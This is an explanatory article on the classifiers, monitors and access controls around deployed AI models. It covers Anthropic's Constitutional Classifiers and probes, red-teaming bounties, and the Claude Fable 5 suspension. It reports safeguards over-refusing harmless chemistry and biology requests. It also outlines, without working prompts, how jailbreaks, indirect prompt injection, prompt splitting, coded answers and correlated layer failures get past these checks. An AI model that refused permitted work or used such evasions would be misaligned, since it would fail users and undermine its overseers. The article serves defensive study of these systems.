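# How classifiers, monitors and access controls around AI models are circumvented, tested and redesigned

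## The layers around a deployed model and three ways they fail

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), train the models to refuse dangerous requests. This training fails often enough that the companies also add separate systems, called safeguard layers, that block, watch or limit what each model does for a user. A classifier scores a request or an answer as allowed or harmful, usually in real time. A monitor reviews activity over a longer period, often after the fact and across many requests. An access control is a rule, enforced by software outside the model, about who may use a capability or which data and tools a model may touch.

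*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists all of these layers as common practice. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a model that can find unknown software flaws and build working attacks on them without human guidance, bases the decision to release the model on such layers together with the model's own training.

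### The path of one request

Suppose a university researcher asks an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email) to read last week's messages from a colleague about a cell culture that keeps dying, and to suggest why. Companies arrange their checks differently, but a request like this typically passes through them in the following order.

The first layer is the account. The provider may know whether the holder has verified their identity and what the account has done before. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company applies stricter refusals to accounts it rates as higher-risk and opens some advanced security work only to selected users. Account information doesn't show what a particular request is for. A thief who takes over a vetted account also gets its permissions, and OpenAI counts compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for. When a business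 builds its own product on the model, the account belongs to the business, and the provider may not know which customer typed a request unless the business passes on an identifier.

An input classifier then scores the text. It may be a language model with written instructions, a smaller, specially trained model, or a linear probe, a classifier that takes very little compute and works from the guarded model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). OpenAI runs a cascade: a fast classifier checks every conversation for biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics and passes whatever it flags to a slower reasoning model, which compares the content with a taxonomy of threats. The cell-culture question would probably be flagged by the fast classifier and then cleared by the reasoning model. The input classifier can use only the request, because the answer does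 not exist yet and the agent has not opened the colleague's emails.

The next layer is the model, which may refuse because of its training. It receives more text than the classifier in front of it: the whole conversation and, once work begins, the emails. But it cannot check who is typing, and both the researcher's request and a stranger's email reach it as text. OpenAI tested the trained refusals with the outer safeguards off, using prompts that automated attackers had written to get past earlier models. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage because the attackers had targeted its predecessors, yet about one prompt in twelve still succeeded against it.

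An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, so it can judge any harmful content directly. In the version OpenAI uses for higher-risk cases, a suspicious pattern in the model's activations pauses the text being sent to the user, and a separate check either blocks the answer or lets it resume. However, the request can give innocent words in the answer a harmful meaning, which a classifier that sees only the answer will miss. For this reason, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* uses a single classifier that receives both the request and the answer.

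Tool permissions determine whether the agent can take an action, such as opening the mailbox or sending a reply. *Baseline Security Controls*, guidance from the American research institute RAND, includes restricting a model to the "minimum necessary privileges" among its measures. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program or person only the access the present task needs. The researcher's agent needs to read mail but not send it. Some permissions are fixed rules and others involve judgement. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside a sandbox (a closed-off area of the computer) and blocks those it rates unsafe. A permission check examines a concrete action, with a file name or a recipient, but often has little evidence of the action's purpose, so if the agent is allowed to send mail, a message to the wrong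 address looks much like a legitimate one.

Monitors come last, and they can cover many interactions at once. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries for the whole account, to find conduct that breaks the rules "only in aggregate". Covering more activity takes time. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised agent actions runs alongside the work and can pause it, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. Monitors also depend on records, and some requests through OpenAI's API carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor cannot join them into one history. Users may object to extensive logging, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and human reviewers are slow. One company's monitor also does not cover what the same person does with another company's model.

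### Three broken assumptions

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. It breaks the assumption that harmful text looks harmful. Classifiers and refusals are both trained on examples of dangerous requests and answers, and a jailbreak disguises the text so that it no longer resembles those examples but the person who set it up can still understand it. Developers respond by giving the classifier more context or by adding the new disguise to the training data, which does little about the next disguise. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "cat-and-mouse dynamic" in which repeated patching can also make a model so cautious that it refuses ordinary medical questions.

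In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. The researcher's agent might forward private files while it drafts its advice on cell cultures. This breaks the assumption that instructions come from the user. The planted text need not look dangerous, because forwarding a file is an everyday request and is wrong here only because the user didn't make it.

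This makes injection hard for any layer that looks for harmful content. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. It measured how often a monitor rated a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. On injection, monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, while monitors that judged the agent's own actions scored 0.99. The test was deliberately hard for the content monitors because the harmless transcripts also contained planted instructions, which the agent had ignored. But whether the agent follows or ignores such instructions is the distinction that matters in practice.

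*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety classifier from Meta, missed 15% of a curated set of violations and 46% of injected instructions. In both tests, it blocked about a tenth of the harmless cases. Training the agent itself to ignore planted instructions also helps. OpenAI reports outside tests in which attackers who had 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

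Prompt splitting divides a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, which breaks the assumption that one request shows the intent. A classifier that checks one message at a time can judge every message correctly and still let the whole task through. The user may do this without disguising or planting anything. In Pramod and colleagues' transcripts, the harmful tasks were split into three to thirteen pieces, with a median of seven. OpenAI expects attackers to spread permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

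The fix is to give some layer a memory, but that layer must also raise the alarm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues also recorded when each monitor first raised the alarm, and gave credit only if this fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. An earlier alarm interrupts an agent that has done nothing harmful, and a later one comes after the stolen data is gone. Monitors that judged actions distinguished split tasks from harmless ones well overall, with a score of 0.95, but every monitor in the study did poorly at raising the alarm within that window.

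### Thresholds and two kinds of error

Many classifiers and monitors produce a score, and the company sets the threshold for blocking. The made-up counts below show one classifier at three thresholds, tested on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (blocks readily) | 970 | 30 | 120 | 880 |
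| Middle | 900 | 100 | 20 | 980 |
| High (blocks seldom) | 700 | 300 | 2 | 998 |

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks or flags. Going from the middle threshold to the low one stops 70 more harmful requests but also blocks 100 more harmless ones. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, and reducing both takes a better classifier. Pramod and colleagues therefore set a limit on false positives, fewer than 10% of harmless transcripts, and measure how much misuse a monitor catches within it. They also point out that misuse is rare in real traffic, unlike in a test set, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

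Real systems show a similar trade-off. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, put safeguarded versions of two OpenAI models through the same test, and OpenAI published the results. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 99% of the harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%, so it missed about half as many harmful requests but refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%. The two models differ in much more than a threshold, so the test does not isolate the trade-off. Before the release, OpenAI warned users that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

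### Defence in depth and its condition

Every layer makes errors, so companies stack them in the hope that one will catch what another misses. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers were adopting this strategy, called defence in depth, by late 2025. It is often pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up.

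How much a second layer adds depends on whether the layers fail independently. Take two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful requests, as in the middle row of the table. If their failures are independent, the second misses a tenth of what the first let through, and together they miss 1%. If they share a blind spot and miss exactly the same requests, together they still miss 10% and the second has added nothing. For miss rates p₁ and p₂ the general formula is

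P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses, 0 for independent layers and 1 for identical ones. In the example this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so even a modest correlation of 0.3 gives a joint miss rate of 3.7%, nearly four times what independence would give.

The gap between independent and correlated failures widens as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai are writing about methods of building safe models, but the same arithmetic applies to layers around a model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recounts that nuclear engineers made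 independence an explicit principle so that "common cause failures" would not defeat several layers at once.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how far the independence condition holds for checks on agents' actions. The test stack had a layer of 174 fixed rules, which match patterns in an action's text, and four AI models acting as judges. Of 1,119 labelled actions, 560 should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but both missed it in 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. The rule layer was less accurate and missed 13.4%, but it and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Adding the rule layer to a judge therefore helped more than adding a second, more accurate judge. In general, a layer's accuracy on its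 own was a poor guide to its value in the stack. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but caught none of the actions that the stacks of three judges had missed.

These figures come from a fixed collection of actions, with nobody trying to defeat the checks. Yang notes that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and on one outside collection the rule layer missed 52.9% even without an attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked a stack of seven safeguards in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* and found that testing layers individually understated how much got through the full stack.

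Adding more AI judges may therefore provide less protection than it appears to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models grow more alike as the models become more capable, so the benefit may also shrink over time. Developers have begun to build layers that differ from one another. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", and Anthropic reports that its probes and its external classifiers pick up different things. Separate training removes one shared cause of failure, but others remain, because a disguise that is new to one layer may be new to all of them.

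Independent layers are less likely to fail together, but independence does not limit the damage if they do. Network engineers limit that damage by assuming breach, which means designing the system as if some layer has already failed, so that the failure does little harm. They suppose an intruder is already inside the network and ask what the intruder can reach from there. The same premise applies to AI. Yang treats the agent as already compromised and evaluates only the checks on what it tries to do. OpenAI isolates its higher-risk research workloads so that an intruder who takes over one should not gain access to the internet or other internal networks. For the researcher with the dying cell culture, assuming breach means using an agent that can read the mailbox but cannot send from it. Even if a planted instruction completely deceived the model, the agent could not email the files to anyone.

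## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Restricting an agent's permissions, such as its ability to send email, offers little protection when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a chemical weapon. Anthropic tries to stop such answers with Constitutional Classifiers, which score requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and can cut an answer off while the model is still writing it. The company published two generations of the design, in 2025 and 2026, and reported how much compute they use and how often people got past them.

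Both generations mainly target universal jailbreaks, meaning single jailbreaks that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain this choice by arguing that making a weapon takes many steps, and that a novice needs detailed, correct help with nearly all of them but can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. In their illustrative model, an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step has only a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting one at all ten steps. The model treats the steps as independent and equally hard, whereas a real attacker can retry a failed question or look elsewhere. The model illustrates why partial success is worth much less than complete success, but it isn't an estimate of the remaining risk.

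### Written rules and synthetic examples

The 2025 system starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules on chemical weapons, for instance, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found that the rules about permitted content were essential for keeping false positives low.

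AI models then turn the rules into training data. One model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes requests for every category in the constitution and then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals. Further steps translate the examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms. Anthropic also adds ordinary questions from contractors. If a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new data.

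Anthropic used this data to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier scores the user's text. The output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score crosses a threshold, the answer stops there. The classifier estimates this early because users read the answer as it appears, and Anthropic can't take back text already on the screen.

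The output classifier has no access to the request, so a user who set up a code with the model could get a harmful answer past it. Sharma and colleagues anticipated this and trained the input classifier to block requests to set up such a code. The protection against coded answers therefore depended on the input classifier recognising those requests.

### Two versions, tested in different ways

Anthropic first built a strict prototype and invited 405 people to attack it over two months, with prizes of up to $15,000. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. An automatic grader compared their results with the answers of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports they submitted had answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's. However, the prototype also refused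 about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product.

The grading probably distorted the result in both directions. According to Sharma and colleagues, the best entries mostly exploited the grader, for example with very long answers that scored points for their length, and many of those answers would have helped a real attacker much less than their scores suggest. But participants earned the reward once an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to push for more.

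Anthropic then built a lighter version for everyday use, with smaller classifiers, many more rules about permitted content and recalibrated thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the work, reports the best-known figures, which come from testing this version. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In the sample of 5,000 conversations used to measure refusals, that increase amounts to 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant.

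The thousands of hours of human effort had therefore tested a system too strict to deploy, while the evidence for the practical system came from automated attacks. A public demonstration in February 2025, which also concerned chemical weapons, let people attack a guarded model by trying to get past eight questions. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

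The demonstration was easier to attack than a live service. Participants could check at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them. Anthropic's deployment plan combines the classifiers with offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who report weaknesses) and a rapid-response process. Even so, a few hundred people managed to bypass the classifiers within a week.

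### Scattered content and coded answers

After more testing, Anthropic reported two general weaknesses of the 2025 design. An attacker could scatter harmless-looking pieces of harmful content through a long context and have the model put them together. An attacker could also have the model answer in coded language, which looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request. Both methods broke the assumption that harmful content would be recognisable in the request alone or the answer alone.

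These attacks also make the model less competent, because it has to do its scientific reasoning while handling the disguise. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude's accuracy was 74.2% normally, 49% under one jailbreak technique and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options, so the first technique removed about half of Claude's margin over guessing and the second removed most of it. An attacker who can't check the answers would have trouble with either. But the gap between the two suggests that the loss depends on the technique, and Anthropic expects that attackers could develop techniques that preserve more of the model's ability.

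Anthropic fixed this with what it calls the exchange classifier, a single classifier that receives both the request and the answer. This exposes coded words and should also make scattered content easier to judge, because the answer shows what the model produced from the pieces. The classifier still scores the answer token by token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

In human red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a safeguard to measure and repair it), the rate of serious findings fell by 53%. The computation used by the classifiers rose by half, a large increase for a system that already added nearly a quarter to the computation needed to run the model. The remaining design changes were mostly attempts to reduce this overhead.

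### The arithmetic of a cascade

To save money, Anthropic turned to a cascade, as OpenAI had. Suppose the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cheap one costs c, and the cheap one passes on a share e of all exchanges. The average cost per exchange is then

cost = c + e.

With a first stage that uses a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passes on 10% of exchanges, the total is 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, a saving of 57%. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total. Even if it passed on nothing, the total would fall only to 0.333, so any further large saving has to come from a first stage that uses less compute.

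Anthropic's two-stage system reduced compute by more than this, to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used, partly because the company also updated the classifiers and optimised how they ran.

The cascade also makes false alarms in the first stage less disruptive. When that stage wrongly flags a harmless exchange, the second check takes extra computation, but the user normally notices nothing. Anthropic can therefore set the first threshold low and catch more harmful exchanges than it could if every flag led to a refusal.

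Missed attacks work the other way. In a cascade, an exchange that the first stage clears never reaches the second, so an attacker needs to get past only one of them. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of harmful exchanges and the second misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the cascade misses

m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂.

With hypothetical miss rates of 2% and 5% for its two stages, a cascade would miss 6.9% overall. Two independent layers with the same miss rates would miss 0.1% if both checked everything. A cascade reduces the compute needed to run a good classifier but gives up some protection. Its first stage must use little compute and be very hard to evade.

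### A probe as the first stage

Anthropic found a much cheaper first stage in a linear probe, which reuses activations that the guarded model computes anyway. The probe joins the activations from all the model's internal layers into one vector φₜ for token t, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = w·φₜ + b.

Here w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the score zₜ into a probability of harm, which is above one half when the score is positive. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe has about 188,000 weights and needs roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

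Scores for single tokens jump around, and in a live system one high score is enough to interrupt an answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores. During training they take the mean over the latest M tokens, with M = 16:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)/16.

In operation, they use a running average, z̄ₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)z̄ₜ₋₁, where α sets the weight of the newest token. This has a similar effect and requires storing only one number between tokens. Smoothing keeps an isolated alarming word from triggering the probe, while a passage that stays alarming still triggers it.

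Training raises a further problem, because each example has one label for the whole exchange while the probe has to give a score at every token. Imagine two exchanges with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. An ordinary training method would label the opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and push the probe towards a probability of 50% for text that is simply harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error by how strongly the probe suspects harm at that point:

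loss = Σₜ λₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with λₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct label y. The setting τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores, and the reported probe uses τ = 1.

Suppose, for example, that the smoothed scores at three points are −3, −2 and 4, which gives weights of about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997. If the exchange is harmful, nearly all of the training signal comes from the third point, where the probe is right, and the low scores at the first two points add almost nothing to the loss. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all of the penalty falls on the third point, which is a confident false alarm. This suits a live system, where a single false alarm can spoil an entire answer.

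Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did worse without the smoothing, without the weighted loss, or with fewer layers. Because the attacks were recorded, the test can't show how the probe holds up against people who adapt their attacks to defeat it. The test therefore gives only limited support to Anthropic's argument that a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its final output.

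On the recorded attacks, the probe's scores and the larger classifier's were also less correlated than those of the two separate classifiers, even though all of them had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's let fewer attacks through than using either alone or combining the two separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on the test data, which usually makes a result look better than it is, but equal weights did nearly as well.

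In the production system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier. The system then decides on the combined score

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.8, so the classifier's score outweighs a mild false alarm from the probe. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier −1, the result is 1.2 because the probe's score is strong enough to outweigh the classifier's. The cascade formula also explains most of the reduction in compute. If the first stage uses almost no compute, the average falls from 0.433 units to about 0.055, an almost eightfold reduction that matches the one Cunningham and colleagues report.

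A probe works only with the model whose activations it learned from, so a developer has to train a new one for every new model. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied how well such probes can be expected to perform. They trained Anthropic's probe design and a simpler one on 20 openly available models. Their error measure is the chance that a probe scores a random harmless example above a random harmful one. With plenty of labelled examples, the error follows

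E(N) = A·N^(−α),

where N is the guarded model's size in billions of parameters (this α is unrelated to the one in the running average). On a test of telling true statements from false ones, the error fell from 0.18 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion, or by about 14% with each doubling. The larger model also needed far fewer labels, about 240 instead of 8,200, to get halfway from guessing to its best result.

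The same pattern held for jailbreaks and planted instructions, although the rate of improvement on the true-or-false test ranged from 7% to 24% per doubling, depending on the model family. Probes should therefore improve as the guarded models grow, without needing much more compute. Like the test on recorded attacks, these experiments used fixed data, so they don't measure how much harder it is to deliberately defeat a larger model's probe.

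### Comparing the four systems

Anthropic compared its designs by giving red-teamers eight forbidden questions and paying them for jailbreaks that worked on as many as possible, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. Answers from a model without safeguards supplied a checklist of key information for each question. A red-teamer's jailbroken answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score, and a universal jailbreak had to pass on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that passed on more than five questions, and calculated the number found per thousand queries.

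| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100.0 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150.0 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system: probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

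The reduction in compute is the best-established improvement. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as fortyfold, which is correct relative to the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive of the four. Relative to the previous generation, it is about 29-fold. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers.

The vulnerability rates support much weaker conclusions, because the production system's rate rests on one finding in about 198,000 queries. At the rate of its predecessor, the two-stage system, that many queries would produce about 1.7 findings on average. If findings turn up at random and the production system is exactly as vulnerable as its predecessor, the chance of seeing one or none is e^(−1.74) × (1 + 1.74), or about 48%. The evidence for an improvement on the last generation is stronger, since at its rate the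 expected number is 3.7, but one or none would still occur about 12% of the time.

The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, or about one query every 32 seconds, so most of the 198,000 attempts must have been variations on a much smaller number of ideas. The single high-risk attack took 30 hours to develop, which is longer than the quickest such attack on any of the other systems but still less than a week's work for a determined attacker.

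Anthropic also changed the tests, starting with the two-stage system. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers practice questions with their checklists, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on more questions and produced more detail. These changes probably made serious findings more likely. If so, the newer systems faced a harder test and the table understates their progress. But the new questions may also have been harder to get answered, which would have the opposite effect, and the published rates don't separate the two.

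Anthropic reports that the production system refused 87% fewer queries than the original classifiers, 0.05% compared with 0.38% in 2025. The drop is about 32% when measured against the last generation, which refused 0.073% according to the table. The final step, from the two-stage system to the production system, greatly reduced the compute the classifiers need but raised the refusal rate from 0.036% to 0.05%.

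The 0.38% is a poor baseline in other ways too. It came from 19 extra refusals, covered only chemical weapons, and counted whole conversations, whereas the 0.05% counts single queries. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the wider set of weapons, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic. Measured against that figure, the improvement since 2025 would be much larger than 87%, so the exact percentage means little.

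No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the production system. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage system. The two systems share much of their design, and the evidence doesn't show a difference between them on the bounty's measure. A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Specialists, including the government testers who have examined several versions of these classifiers, may succeed where bounty hunters don't.

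### The classifiers in service

Anthropic had a similar concern about its own tests. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company might have to stop attackers more sophisticated than a bounty could simulate, so in February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks more effectively than all its bounty participants combined. In October it reported that it had met the goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes an automated red-teaming system that attempted the eight questions from that year's biology bounties against three generations of production classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

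The comparison ranks attacks and doesn't establish that any of the classifiers failed completely. It does change the value of bounty results as evidence, because hours of human effort are a reasonable measure of a safeguard's strength only if attacks require human effort. The same speed also helps Anthropic, which can look for weaknesses before a release and after every change.

Some failures involve no attack on the classifier. During the 2025 bounty, Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software error that let up to 128 tokens of an answer reach the user after the output classifier had flagged it. A larger gap came to light in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the biology classifiers had been inactive for those chats over eleven months. The assumption that every answer passes through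 a working classifier failed in both cases. Cunningham and colleagues, who also found infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks, recommend testing the deployed system end to end as well as the classifier.

Anthropic has since added a monitor that, like the probe, reuses work the model has already done. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude judges each conversation right after it responds. Prompted by a short added instruction, Claude reports whether the conversation involves a harmful request, of what kind, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the system still holds the processed conversation in memory.

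With the threshold set for 1% false positives, the self-assessments on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it marked high priority. These percentages measure agreement with another AI classifier, which also makes errors. A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for a classifier that blocks answers, but is more tolerable in a monitor that sorts conversations for review. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

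False positives in the real-time classifiers remain a problem for scientists working in chemistry and biology. The 0.05% refusal rate is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with those fields. If these scientists sent 1% of queries and received all the refusals, one in twenty of their queries would be refused. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in false positives was more noticeable for chemistry questions, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

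In August 2026, Anthropic addressed this for Fable 5 by returning to the first step of the method. It rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The new version blocks far fewer harmless biology requests than the one Fable 5 launched with. Rewriting the rules let Anthropic choose which kinds of biology to allow, whereas a higher threshold would have let through more of everything the classifier had learned to flag. The classifier still generally blocks harmful requests and research with both peaceful and harmful uses.

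## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Before Anthropic rewrote Claude Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, the model's cybersecurity safeguards had already caused a dispute with the US government. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, the government imposed export controls on the model and Anthropic switched it off for all customers. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. The company and the government disagreed about how much harm the jailbreak could do, and they had no common scale for judging it. Anthropic published a draft scale soon after the model returned.

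### A weaker model in reserve

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Someone who got past all of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards would therefore have roughly the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above those of all but the most skilled human experts.

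Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the system normally passes it to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user, rather than refusing. Anthropic calls this a fallback. False positives do less harm this way because the user still gets a competent answer, so the company can tolerate more of them.

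Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. That figure isn't directly comparable with the refusal rates for its weapons classifiers, which count single queries. If sessions average 20 requests and 5% of sessions involve a fallback, the system diverts at least 0.25% of requests. That is five times the 0.05% that Anthropic reported for the classifiers it described in January.

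Users' experiences also differed widely from the average. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a biologist would get Opus 4.8 nearly every time, because Anthropic diverted almost all biology requests at launch. It no longer thought that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough, and a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Users complained at once, and within three days Anthropic acknowledged that many found the safeguards too broad. It also apologised for some safeguards that users couldn't see. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's 11 June explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and made those fallbacks visible too. Users could then see which model was answering them, but attackers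 could also tell more easily when they had been caught.

Before release, participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short testing period. Anthropic said at launch that it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely.

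### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a partner of the company, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent directly. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the finding, and the NSA replied that it believed the model's guardrails could be removed.

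An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. But an Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and didn't explain the threat.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, published the administration's version the next day. According to Fortune (2026), he said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks also said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. A source close to the company disputed Sacks's account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls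 on latest AI models*, saying that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

A misunderstanding could explain part of the gap. According to another Fortune (2026) report, Anthropic argued in these calls that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other available models could achieve the same result. Officials replied that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities. Someone who wanted an immediate fix could have heard Anthropic's argument as a refusal, even if the company meant it as a reason to look at the evidence first.

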